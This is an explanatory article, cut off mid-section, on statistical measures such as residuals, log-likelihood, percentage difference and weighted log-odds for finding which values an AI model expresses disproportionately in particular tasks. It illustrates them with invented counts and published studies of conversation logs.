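# Statistical methods for finding which values an AI model expresses in which tasks

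## How values are counted by task, and what makes one overrepresented

Many requests people make to AI models have no single correct answer, such as whether to leave a job or how to settle a quarrel with a partner. The model's response favours some considerations over others. For example, advising someone to agree on limits with their partner gives weight to healthy boundaries, while advising them to listen first gives weight to empathy. Researchers call such a consideration an expressed value when they can find it in the model's responses, whether or not the model holds that value internally.

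Researchers can now use language models to record the values expressed in hundreds of thousands of conversations, far more than people could read. They then compare tasks, the kinds of help users asked for, to find values that are unusually common in one of them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) found that "healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common when users asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for relationship advice. Auditors inside or outside the developer can use such findings to check how a model behaves in practice. But "unusually common" can be defined in several ways, and each definition produces a different list of values from the same conversations.

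### From conversations to a table

Analysts start with a corpus, a large collection of conversations. They often discard purely factual ones, such as requests for a chemical formula, because these leave little room for values. A labeller, usually a separate language model, then reads each remaining conversation and records the task and the values expressed in the AI's responses.

The labeller can name values in its own words or choose from a fixed list. Free naming picks up values that nobody thought to list, but it can split one value's count between near-synonyms, such as "healthy boundaries" and "personal boundaries". Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) used a fixed list, made by merging 3,307 freely named values into 339 broader ones. Claude then marked each value on the list as present or absent in every conversation. Tasks need similar decisions, because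 "relationship advice" can be its own category or part of "personal advice". The labeller also makes mistakes, and may make more in some tasks than in others.

The result is a table with a row for each value and a column for each task. Each cell holds the observed count, which is the number of conversations with that task in which the value appears. For example, suppose a corpus holds 100,000 conversations, 2,000 of them relationship advice, and the table covers three values: helpfulness, healthy boundaries and filial piety (respect and care for one's parents).

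| Value (invented counts) | Relationship advice (2,000 conversations) | All other tasks (98,000) | Whole corpus (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 560 | 22,440 | 23,000 |
| Healthy boundaries | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Filial piety | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The full table would have hundreds or thousands of rows. Its columns would not add up to the number of conversations, because the model can express several values or none in one conversation.

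### Why raw counts and percentages mislead

Ranking a task's values by raw count mostly picks out the values that are common everywhere. Helpfulness has the highest count in relationship advice, with 560 conversations, but it would also rank near the top for cover letters and holiday plans, because it appears in 23 percent of the whole corpus.

Converting the counts to percentages of the task's conversations does not help, because dividing every count by the same 2,000 leaves the values in the same order. Helpfulness appears in 28 percent of the relationship conversations, healthy boundaries in 10 percent and filial piety in 0.15 percent.

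An analyst could instead calculate the share of a value's appearances that fall within the task. That share is 2.4 percent for helpfulness, 40 percent for healthy boundaries and 75 percent for filial piety. This measure reverses the order, and filial piety's top rank is based on four conversations. The share also depends on the size of the task. If relationship advice made up half of the corpus, it would contain about half of the appearances of every value unrelated to it.

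What both percentages lack is a baseline. The usual one is the expected count, the number of times the value would appear in the task if value and task were unrelated:

expected count = row total × column total ÷ grand total

The row total is the number of conversations that express the value, the column total is the number with the task, and the grand total is the number in the corpus. Relationship advice makes up 2 percent of the invented corpus, so if task and value were unrelated, it would account for about 2 percent of the conversations that express each value. For helpfulness, the expected count is 23,000 × 2,000 ÷ 100,000, or 460.

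| Value (invented counts) | Observed | Expected | Observed minus expected | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 560 | 460 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Healthy boundaries | 200 | 10 | 190 | 20 |
| Filial piety | 3 | 0.08 | 2.92 | 37.5 |

A value is overrepresented in a task when its observed count exceeds its expected count. All three values are overrepresented, but their ranking depends on whether the analyst subtracts the expected count from the observed count or divides by it.

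The expected count also depends on whether the analyst counts conversations, as above, or every recorded value. Suppose the labeller recorded 400,000 values in the corpus, an average of four per conversation, and 10,000 of them in relationship advice, an average of five. Relationship advice would then hold 2.5 percent of all recorded values. The expected count for helpfulness would rise to 575, so the same 560 appearances would make it slightly underrepresented. Both methods are valid, but counting conversations compares how often users meet a value, while counting recorded values compares its share of everything the labeller found.

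### Compared with what

The conversations that supply the baseline are the reference set. The formula above uses the whole corpus, including the task itself, but many analysts compare the task with only the remaining conversations. The choice hardly matters for helpfulness, which has a rate of 23 percent in the whole corpus and 22.9 percent outside relationship advice. It matters much more for healthy boundaries, because so many of that value's appearances are in relationship advice. Healthy boundaries is 20 times as common there as in the whole corpus, and almost 33 times as common as in the remaining conversations.

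A narrower reference set can change whether a value counts as overrepresented. Suppose "healthy boundaries" appears in 10 percent of conversations giving relationship advice and 8 percent of those about friends, parents and colleagues. The value would barely stand out in relationship advice compared with other personal advice, although it would stand out sharply compared with a corpus full of marketing copy and short stories. An auditor needs the narrow comparison to learn what sets romantic advice apart from other personal advice, and the broad one to learn where in the whole service users meet the value.

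### The size of a difference and the evidence for it

An effect size, such as the ratio of observed to expected count or the gap between two percentages, measures how large a difference is. It does not show how easily chance could have produced that difference. If a value appears three times where 0.08 appearances were expected, the ratio is very large, but one conversation more or less would change it by a third.

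To judge the part that chance plays, analysts use the standard error, the typical amount by which a figure would vary from one random sample to the next. If value and task were unrelated, the standard error of an observed count would be

√(expected count × (1 − value's share of the corpus) × (1 − task's share of the corpus))

For helpfulness, the standard error is √(460 × 0.77 × 0.98), or about 18.6. The observed count is 100 above the expected count, which is 5.4 standard errors. A difference expressed in standard errors is a z-score, and statisticians call this one the adjusted residual. For healthy boundaries, the adjusted residual is about 61.

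When value and task are unrelated and the counts are reasonably large, z-scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, so about 5 percent of them fall more than 1.96 from zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. This threshold works for a single test, but in a table with many cells it lets through too many chance results. With 1,000 values and 100 tasks, there are 100,000 cells to test, and up to about 5,000 of them would pass by chance even if no value were related to any task. Analysts of large tables therefore use a much stricter threshold.

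Statistical significance is easy to mistake for importance. If the invented corpus were ten times as large, with every proportion unchanged, the z-score for helpfulness would rise from 5.4 to 17, but its ratio would stay at 1.2 and users would notice no difference. In a large enough corpus, almost every value is significantly over- or underrepresented in almost every task.

Very small counts cause the opposite problem. The formula gives filial piety a z-score of about 10, which on the normal curve would correspond to a chance of less than one in a trillion trillion. But a value that appears four times can only have a count from zero to four in any task, and the normal curve approximates such a small count poorly. Calculated directly, the chance that at least three of the four appearances fall in relationship advice is about 3 in 100,000. That is unlikely for any one cell, but it could happen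 somewhere in a table of 100,000 cells.

Analysts have four main ways of turning such a table, or the text behind it, into a list of distinctive values or themes:

- Keyness statistics, which come from corpus linguistics (the study of language through large collections of text), rank values by the strength of the evidence that their rates in the task and the reference set differ.
- Weighted log-odds compare the odds of a value in the task with its odds in the reference set, use imaginary extra data to pull the comparison towards no difference, and divide the result by its standard error.
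- Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count, so it ranks values purely by how far they exceed expectation.
- Structural topic models infer themes from the text itself and estimate how the task changes how common each theme is and how it is worded.

### Who has the conversations

The largest corpora are the private logs of AI companies, but even company staff do not necessarily work with the conversations directly. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool that Anthropic's researchers use, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Claude reads the conversations, and the researchers see only totals. Huang and colleagues could therefore cross-tabulate only two attributes at a time by default, such as value and task.

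Outsiders can download several public corpora. The best known is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which contains about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The conversations came from people who agreed to the release of their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. With the full text, an outsider can run any labeller, build the whole table and check doubtful labels by reading. Labelling can be inexpensive. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to have a language model label refusals. Labelling values would cost more because the labeller has to read every response, not just the first.

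WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, so analysts can check roughly whether a value appears across many users or only a few. The check is rough because addresses change and people share them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats user-level results from WildChat with caution for this reason, and excludes data from September 2024 onwards because of huge unexplained spikes in traffic. The other large public corpus, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. It has no user identifiers, as Kireyev notes, so even this rough check is impossible.

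The latest WildChat release covers April 2023 to July 2025 and, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), omits conversations flagged as toxic. A model is most likely to refuse or warn in those conversations, so a table built without them probably understates values such as harm prevention. Researchers can apply for a restricted version that includes them.

Other corpora come from different groups of users. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude and three other services chose to share publicly. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States.

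No public corpus is a neutral sample of AI use. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to guess which of seven corpora a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. When they matched conversations from pairs of corpora by purpose, topic, type of follow-up and length, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. So two corpora can contain the same mix of tasks and still differ in what users write within each task, which could well change the values a model expresses in reply.

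Companies have also begun to release figures from their own logs. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers how widely ChatGPT has been adopted, where its users live and how much they use it for work. Huang and colleagues released their list of values with the frequency of each. Those frequencies are the row totals of a value-by-task table, which are not enough on their own to work out which values are overrepresented in which task.

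In a 2026 pilot programme, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the groups received the totals, which are now public. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford group's work, which included questions about the stakes of a task and how much control users kept. The group received the size of each category and a cross-tabulation of the answers to every pair of questions.

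If one question concerned values and another tasks, such a cross-tabulation would be a value-by-task table, from which an outsider could compute observed counts, expected counts and z-scores. But with only totals for pairs, the outsider could not hold a third attribute constant, such as the user's language, or reread a conversation that looks mislabelled. Rare values would also be missing, because Anthropic withholds any category, or overlap between two categories, with too few users, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Filial piety, with three conversations in relationship advice, would almost certainly fall below the minimum, which Anthropic plans to raise substantially.

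In the pilot, the outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

### Three things an auditor may want to know

Some auditors want to describe the logs they have. In the invented corpus, for example, the model expressed healthy boundaries in 10 percent of relationship conversations and 0.5 percent of all conversations. If the labeller has read every conversation of interest, these figures have no sampling error, and their accuracy depends only on the labels. An auditor still has to know how the conversations were chosen. For its 2026 study of values across models and languages, Anthropic drew equal numbers of conversations from three Claude models and 20 languages. Each language supplied 5 percent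 of the sample regardless of its share of real use, so the overall totals do not describe ordinary traffic.

Other auditors want to estimate what future conversations will contain, so they treat the logs as a sample and need a standard error. The standard error covers only random sampling error, and the usual formula assumes that conversations are independent, which is doubtful when one user contributes fifty of them. The estimate also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones, and collecting more conversations with an old model does not correct for its replacement by a new one. Huang and colleagues used conversations from one week in February 2025, 91 percent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 2026 study, Anthropic compared newer models, which differed from one another. Opus 4.7 leaned towards values such as harm reduction, and Sonnet 4.6 towards accommodating the user.

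The most ambitious aim is to describe the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to respond across a range of requests, including ones nobody has made yet. Logs record only the model's replies to the people who happened to use it. If users who ask for relationship advice often bring up boundaries themselves, a model that echoes its users would produce the same 200 conversations as a model that raises the subject unprompted. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to compare conversations in which users mentioned boundaries with ones in which they didn't, or put the same questions to several models.

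## Keyness statistics: ranking values by the evidence for a difference

The quickest way to list a task's distinctive values is to test whether each value's rate differs between the task and the reference set, then sort the values by the test result. Corpus linguists have ranked words this way since the 1990s, and they call a word's score its keyness. A value has high keyness when the difference between its two rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

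An analyst needs only four counts for each value and has no model to fit, so scoring thousands of values takes seconds. The counts can come from published totals, which helps when a company will release nothing else. A value that appears in only three or four conversations gets a low score, however unevenly those conversations are distributed, because so few cannot provide much evidence of a difference. The ranking therefore helps an auditor who has time to investigate only ten values start with the differences least likely to be due to chance.

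### Log-likelihood

The most used keyness statistic is log-likelihood, or G². It starts from a two-by-two table. Here is the one for healthy boundaries in the invented corpus, with expected counts in brackets:

| Healthy boundaries (invented counts) | Relationship advice | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the value | 200 (10) | 300 (490) |
| Conversations without it | 1,800 (1,990) | 97,700 (97,510) |

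Suppose that every conversation in a column has the same chance, p, of expressing the value, independently of the others. The probability that k conversations out of n express it is then proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Statisticians call this quantity the likelihood of p. It is highest when p equals the observed proportion, k ÷ n.

The analyst calculates the likelihood for healthy boundaries under two assumptions. If relationship advice and all other tasks share one rate, the best estimate is 500 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5 percent. If each has its own rate, the best estimates are 10 percent for relationship advice and 0.31 percent for all other tasks. Two rates always fit the counts at least as well as one, so the evidence for a difference is how much better they fit. Here, the observed counts are about 10^200 times as probable under two rates as under one.

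G² is twice the natural logarithm of that ratio. Some algebra turns it into a sum over the four cells of the table:

G² = 2 × sum of [observed × ln(observed ÷ expected)]

For healthy boundaries, the four terms are 599.1, −147.2, −180.6 and 190.2. They add up to 461.5, so G², which is twice that sum, is 923. For helpfulness, the counts are about 950,000 times as probable with two separate rates as with one shared rate, and G² is 27.5. For filial piety, they are about 13,500 times as probable, and G² is 19.0.

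The doubling puts G² on a standard scale. If the two rates are equal and the counts are large enough, G² behaves like a squared z-score, which follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A G² above 3.84 (1.96 squared) is therefore significant at the 5 percent level. Corpus linguists usually require 6.63, the threshold for the 1 percent level. G² is also positive for underrepresented values, so the analyst has to check the counts to see whether a value is overrepresented or underrepresented.

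### Chi-square and the adjusted residual

An older statistic, Pearson's chi-square, uses the same observed and expected counts:

chi-square = sum of [(observed − expected)² ÷ expected]

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that replacing the exact probabilities in G² with the normal curve gives chi-square. This approximation works well if the expected counts are more than about 5.

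The adjusted residual measures the gap between a cell's observed and expected counts in standard errors. An analyst can calculate it for every cell in a large table of values and tasks using only the cell's count and the row, column and grand totals, without building a separate two-by-two table for each pair. Its square equals the chi-square of the two-by-two table for that value and task. Unlike chi-square, the residual also shows the direction of the difference, since it is positive when a value is overrepresented in a task and negative when it is underrepresented.

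| Value (invented counts) | G² | Chi-square | Adjusted residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 27.5 | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Healthy boundaries | 923 | 3,702 | 60.8 |
| Filial piety | 19.0 | 109 | 10.4 |

G² and chi-square are nearly equal for helpfulness, which has a large expected count in every cell. For filial piety, which has an expected count of 0.08 in relationship advice, chi-square is almost six times as large as G². As a result, filial piety ranks second by chi-square or adjusted residual but last by G².

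G² is more trustworthy than the residual here. A G² of 19.0 corresponds to a chance of about 1.3 in 100,000, the same order of magnitude as the exact figure of 3 in 100,000. The residual implies a chance that is far too small.

### From rare word pairs to keywords

Errors of this kind led Dunning to propose G² for text. Most distinct words are rare. In English news reports, words that each occur less than once in 50,000 words make up 20 to 30 percent of the text and include most of the technical vocabulary. If a word has an expected count of 0.01, the true chance of seeing it at least once is about 1 in 100, but the normal curve gives about 3 in 10^23.

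Dunning tried both statistics on 31,777 words of financial text from the Union Bank of Switzerland to find adjacent words that occurred together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Pairs that occurred only once dominated the top of the chi-square list, including "write offs", "window frames" and a misspelling, "sees posibilities". The G² list began with "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". Only 11 of the 2,693 pairs met the conditions for chi-square, and all 11 contained the word "the".

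Dunning used the test statistic to rank word pairs by strength of association, rather than to establish whether the words in a pair were related, because words in real text nearly always are. Dunning also suggested comparing specialised text with general text in the same way, to find the words characteristic of a field. Corpus linguists call this keyword analysis, and the comparison of a task's values with those of a reference set is modelled directly on it.

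Looking back in *Surprise and Coincidence*, Dunning (2008) stressed how simple the method was and listed applications as distant from linguistics as species identification, music recommendation and insurance risk assessment. Lancaster University's guide to significance tests for corpora warns that the chi-square test is unreliable when any cell is below about 5, especially if the table's total is very large, as it usually is with text.

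G² is also an approximation. Fisher's exact test computes the probability directly, as in the filial piety example, and Dunning thought such methods might prove even better. Moore wrote in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (2004) that the use of G² for rare events was still controversial, and compared G² with Fisher's test on pairs of words from two languages.

### How *Values in the Wild* used residuals

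*Values in the Wild*, which Anthropic released in April 2025, is the main study to apply these statistics to an AI model's values. Huang and colleagues began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro services. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to rate how much each response depended on interpretation, from 1 to 4. Checking whether a database query is valid is level 1, debugging a function is level 2, planning two weeks in Italy is level 3, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian is level 4. They kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 percent of the sample.

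The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet read these conversations and labelled the values in Claude's responses, including implied ones, using one to four words for each. For example, if a user complained that their role at work was a poor match and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of four values per conversation and 3,307 different values overall. The five most common were helpfulness (23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of conversations, which would be about 120 or fewer.

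Claude 3.5 Haiku identified the tasks by answering one question about what the user had asked the assistant to do. Automatic clustering sorted the answers into 6,745 base-level tasks, then into 458 broader ones and 30 very broad ones. The researchers grouped the values the same way, ending with five domains. Practical values made up 31.4 percent of everything the labeller recorded, epistemic values (those concerned with knowledge) 22.2 percent, social values 21.4 percent, protective values 13.9 percent and personal values 11.1 percent.

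Huang and colleagues then calculated adjusted residuals for pairs of values and tasks. They treated a residual as significant if it exceeded 4.33, a stricter cut-off than 1.96 because they were testing 3,307 values at once. These are some of the values that stood out:

| Task | Distinctive values |
|---|---|
| Relationship advice | Healthy boundaries, mutual respect |
| Analysing controversial historical events | Historical accuracy |
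| Technology ethics and AI governance | Human agency |
| Philosophical discussion of AI consciousness | Intellectual humility |
| Media analysis | Truth-seeking, critical thinking |
| Science fiction writing | Creative collaboration |
| Marketing for beauty products | Expertise, safety first, ethical marketing |
| Organisational design and human resources | Employee wellbeing, organisational effectiveness |

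Historical accuracy had a residual of 24.55 in the analysis of controversial events, and creative collaboration had one of 20.73 in science fiction. The researchers also compared the values in Claude's responses with those that users stated. When users said they valued efficiency, it was overrepresented in Claude's responses, with a residual of 271.38. When users valued deception, the distinctive values in the responses were ethical integrity, harm prevention and honesty.

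The team used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a value's frequency across tasks divided by its mean, to find values that hardly depended on the task. Transparency varied least, followed by helpfulness and thoroughness, so the most common values were also among those that varied least. The rare values included "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation", most of which appeared in about 0.01 percent of conversations, or roughly 30. Particular tasks accounted for many of these cases, and the researchers passed suspected jailbreaks (attempts to get round the model's safeguards) to Anthropic's safety teams.

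Huang and colleagues chose residuals over raw percentages because percentages ignore how common a value is overall, and over odds ratios because those are unstable when counts are small. The odds of a value are the number of conversations with it divided by the number without it. If a value has appeared only a few times, one extra conversation can greatly change the ratio between two odds.

Residuals can also use the prompts as a baseline. *VAL-Bench* (2025) extracted the values that a set of prompts called for and compared their frequencies with those of the values in models' answers. It used the plain Pearson residual, which divides the difference between the observed and expected counts by the square root of the expected count, without further adjustment. Because the prompts supply the expected counts, a positive residual means that a model expressed a value more than its prompts called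 for, regardless of what it did in other tasks. One of the ten most overrepresented values for OpenAI's gpt-5-chat was "pragmatism over principle".

### Does a larger residual mean a stronger association?

Huang and colleagues wrote that residuals follow a normal distribution and therefore allow meaningful comparisons between pairs. For example, they said that historical accuracy is more strongly associated with controversial history (24.55) than creative collaboration is with science fiction (20.73). They repeated the claim in an appendix to the version published at the COLM conference later in 2025. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic went further and wrote that larger numbers indicate "a more disproportionate number of appearances" of a value.

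That reading does not hold if "disproportionate" refers to the ratio of observed to expected count. When the value and the task each make up a small share of the corpus, the residual is approximately

(ratio − 1) × √(expected count)

For a fixed ratio, the residual therefore grows with the square root of the expected count, and so with the square root of the sample size. Suppose the invented corpus had only 200 conversations giving relationship advice, 20 of which expressed healthy boundaries, and the value's total was still 500. The value would still appear in 10 percent of the task's conversations and be 20 times as common there as in the whole corpus, but its residual would fall from 60.8 to 19.1.

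The two values in the published example could even switch places if they were ranked by the ratio of observed to expected counts. If historical accuracy had an expected count of 100 in its task, a residual of 24.55 would mean that it appeared about 3.5 times as often as expected. If creative collaboration had an expected count of 25, a residual of 20.73 would mean that it appeared about 5.1 times as often as expected.

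The efficiency result shows how far the two measures can diverge in real data. Users stated that they valued efficiency in 2.6 percent of conversations, and Claude's responses expressed it in 6.6 percent. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 0.17 percent of conversations, and the actual figure was 0.95 percent. Efficiency therefore answered efficiency about 5.5 times as often as expected. That is a clear association, but nothing like as extreme as a residual of 271 suggests. (Counted by conversation, these percentages would give a residual of about 110, so the published figure presumably comes from a table with a different unit.)

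The researchers' claim is right in one sense, because ranking values by residual within a single table gives the same order as ranking them by correlation. Dividing a residual by the square root of the number of conversations gives the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no attributes, and this divisor is the same for every residual in the table. Phi does not grow with the sample, and it is 0.19 for healthy boundaries, 0.03 for filial piety and 0.02 for helpfulness. But it does depend on how common the value and the task are. In the example with 200 conversations, phi falls to 0.06, although users who ask for relationship advice encounter the value just as often.

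Even this defence does not hold across tables of different sizes. Huang and colleagues compared models using 301,753 subjective conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 9,218 with Claude 3 Opus. The same association would produce a residual almost six times as large for Sonnet. The study sensibly used percentages for this comparison.

The normal approximation is also unreliable for most cells in a table of this kind, because their expected counts are too small. An average base-level task in the study would contain about 46 conversations. A value that appears 120 times in the whole sample would have an expected count of about 0.02 in such a task, so a single appearance would give a residual of about 7, above the cut-off of 4.33. In an average task at the next level up, three appearances would be enough to exceed the cut-off. The privacy rules removed values and tasks found in only a few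 conversations, but a value and a task can each be fairly common and still occur together only once. Headline findings such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice probably rest on many more conversations, though a residual above 4.33 does not guarantee it.

### The linguists' dispute over evidence and size

Corpus linguists had already argued about the same problem with words. Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, pointed out that a keyword is usually defined as a word that is unusually frequent compared with some norm. Yet researchers ranked keywords by a significance statistic, which measures how sure they can be that the frequencies differ at all. The choice of statistic matters because most studies examine only the top of the list, typically the first 100 words.

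To see how much it matters, they compared British broadsheet newspapers from 1993 (96 million words) with the same papers from 2005 (156 million words). "The" ranked second by log-likelihood, with a G² of 32,366, although its frequency differed by only 9.7 percent. For such words, they wrote, analysts can be "highly confident that there is a very small frequency difference". "Serb" and "British" ranked 33rd and 34th, but "Serb" was almost 1,500 percent more frequent in the 1993 papers and "British" only 47 percent.

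They proposed ranking by the percentage difference instead:

%DIFF = (rate in the task − rate in the reference set) ÷ rate in the reference set × 100

The original formula has a study corpus in place of the task. When Gabrielatos and Marchi ranked the newspaper keywords by each measure, only three words appeared in both top-100 lists. For two smaller collections from the *Guardian*, the lists shared 38 words.

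Log Ratio is a similar measure, which Andrew Hardie introduced for the corpus tool CQPweb in *Log Ratio*, a post for CASS, a research centre at Lancaster. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a word's rate in the first corpus to its rate in the second. A score of 0 means that the rates are equal, and each additional point doubles the ratio, so a word with a score of 3 is eight times as frequent in the first corpus. Scores near 0 identify words whose rates hardly differ between the corpora, whereas a low G² may only mean that there is little data.

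In the invented corpus, with all other tasks as the reference set, the effect sizes produce yet another order:

| Value (invented counts) | G² | %DIFF | Log Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 27.5 | 22% | 0.3 |
| Healthy boundaries | 923 | 3,167% | 5.0 |
| Filial piety | 19.0 | 14,600% | 7.2 |

Filial piety now ranks first, although it appears in only four conversations. If one of its three appearances in relationship advice had been in another task instead, the ratio between its two rates would have dropped from 147 to 49. A value that never appears in the reference set is a worse problem, because its ratio can't be calculated without dividing by zero. Gabrielatos and Marchi suggested replacing the zero with 10^-19, but then a value found in one relationship conversation and nowhere else would have a %DIFF of about 500 quadrillion percent.

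For this reason they recommended using %DIFF only for differences that are also statistically significant, so that the analyst filters by evidence and then ranks by size. Filtering has a limited effect, because a value that barely passes can still rank first. Filial piety easily passes the linguists' usual G² threshold of 6.63. It also passes the much stricter cut-off of 4.33, which corresponds to a G² of about 18.7, although its exact probability of 3 in 100,000 would fail the same standard.

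Huang and colleagues used a version of this two-step procedure elsewhere in their study. They sorted Claude's responses by how much they supported or resisted the user's values, then reported odds ratios for the associations with significant residuals. The odds that Claude was mildly resisting the user were 490 times as high when it expressed "responsible gambling" as when it didn't. For some other comparisons, they reported percentages as a more intuitive measure of practical importance.

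Anthropic's 2026 study moved further towards effect sizes. It condensed its values into four scales and reported each model's average position in standard deviations, a measure that does not grow with the number of conversations. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution. The researchers could therefore report that the differences between models were detectable but small relative to the variation between conversations, which a list of residuals would not have shown.

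Other corpus linguists defend log-likelihood for some purposes, arguing that the right ranking depends on the research question and on whether the researcher is studying a single text, a collection or a very large corpus. Log-likelihood tends to favour fairly common words, which characterise a genre as a whole. Odds ratios tend to favour specialised words that occur in fewer places, which may be more useful to someone looking for an unusual theme. The same applies to values. An auditor who wants to know what the model's relationship advice is generally like learns more from 190 extra conversations about healthy boundaries than from three about filial piety.

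Some of these linguists pair G² with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support a difference with how well they support no difference. A common approximation subtracts the natural logarithm of the sample size from G². With 100,000 conversations, this subtracts 11.5, leaving 16.0 for helpfulness and 7.5 for filial piety. Results above 10 are usually considered very strong evidence, and those between 6 and 10 strong. The correction makes it harder for trivial differences to reach these thresholds in a huge corpus, but it doesn't change the ranking because the same number is subtracted from every value's G².

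Keyness measures can also be compared empirically. The linguist Sönning tested 32 of them on finding verbs typical of academic writing. He checked how well each ranking matched an established academic word list and whether it stayed stable when the study was repeated. The measures differed notably on both counts. The same test is not yet possible for values, because there is no comparable reference list of, for example, the values an AI model ought to express in relationship advice.

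### What an auditor can say

Ranking values by G² shows where the evidence of a difference in rate between the task and the reference set is strongest, provided that the conversations are independent and the labels are accurate. Ranking by adjusted residual shows the same thing, but only for cells with expected counts above about 5. Neither ranking justifies calling the top value the most characteristic or the most strongly associated unless the auditor defines those terms.

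A careful auditor therefore reports the rates alongside the score. In the invented corpus, the auditor could report that the model expressed healthy boundaries in 10 percent of relationship conversations and 0.3 percent of others, with a G² of 923.

A value that is much more common in one task than elsewhere can still be missing from the list if the task has few conversations. Suppose a worrying value appears in 1 percent of all conversations and 4 percent of those in one task. If the task has 1,000 conversations, the residual is 9.6, above the 4.33 cut-off, and the value makes the list. If the task has 100, the residual is 3.0 and the value is left off, although users of that task meet it just as often. To rule out a large difference in a small task, an auditor needs more conversations or a range of plausible sizes for the difference.

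## Weighted log-odds: ranking by a difference shrunk towards the average

Ranking values by G² can put small differences near the top if there is plenty of evidence for them. Ranking by a ratio puts large differences near the top, even if they depend on only four conversations. Weighted log-odds are a compromise between the two. The analyst starts from a ratio, adds imaginary data to both groups to move the ratio towards no difference, and divides its logarithm by a standard error.

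Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn set out the method in *Fightin' Words* (2008) to find the words that separate Democratic from Republican speeches in the US Senate. Its main advantage is that it scores every word or value by the same rule, so the analyst needs no list of words to ignore and no minimum count. A value that never appears in one group still gets a finite score. The calculation uses only counts, so it is about as quick as G².

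### How the score works

Monroe and colleagues model a party's speech on a topic as repeated rolls of a weighted die with one face for each word in the vocabulary. If the party's senators speak n words, they roll the die n times, and y is the number of times a particular word comes up. The counts for all the words together form a multinomial draw. The analyst wants to know how the weights of the two parties' dice differ.

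The simplest estimate of a word's probability is its observed share, y ÷ n. But this gives a probability of zero to any word that a party happened not to use. Monroe and colleagues therefore add a prior, in the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before anyone counts the words. In practice, it works like extra data. The estimated probability becomes

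(y + α) ÷ (n + α₀)

Here α is the number of imaginary uses of the word, and α₀ is the total number of imaginary words.

An uninformative prior adds the same small number, such as 0.01, to every word's count. An informative prior adds more to words that are common in general. The amount added, α, is α₀ multiplied by the word's share of some background collection. The estimate then lies between the party's own rate and the background rate. This pull towards the background rate is called shrinkage, and it gets stronger as α₀ grows.

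The analyst then compares the odds in the two groups. With T for the task and R for the reference set, the log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y_T + α) ÷ (n_T + α₀ − y_T − α)] − ln[(y_R + α) ÷ (n_R + α₀ − y_R − α)]

Each fraction divides the appearances, real and imaginary, by the non-appearances. As with Log Ratio, zero means no difference and a positive score means that the value is more common in the task. Because of the logarithm, doubling the odds and halving them give scores of the same size with opposite signs.

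The variance of δ, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

1 ÷ (y_T + α) + 1 ÷ (n_T + α₀ − y_T − α) + 1 ÷ (y_R + α) + 1 ÷ (n_R + α₀ − y_R − α)

A count of only a few appearances makes one of these terms large. The score used for ranking is

z = δ ÷ √variance

For words, the two terms for non-appearances are usually tiny, and Monroe and colleagues also give a shorter formula without them. The shorter formula is unreliable for common values. In the invented corpus, helpfulness appears in 28 percent of the relationship conversations, and dropping the two terms would raise its z-score from 5.4 to 6.3 before any prior is applied.

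Values also differ from words in that each roll of the die produces exactly one word, whereas a conversation can express several values or none. An analyst can keep the original model by treating each recorded value as a roll, or can treat each value separately as present or absent, so that n is the number of conversations and the die has only two faces. The second version suits data such as those from Anthropic's 2026 study, which labelled values as present or absent. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) likewise counted the documents that contained a word, because the aim was to measure how widely people and ChatGPT used it, not how often they repeated it.

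### Senate speeches about abortion

Monroe and colleagues tested a series of measures on speeches about abortion from the 106th Congress (1999–2000). They chose a familiar debate so that readers could tell whether a list of partisan words made sense.

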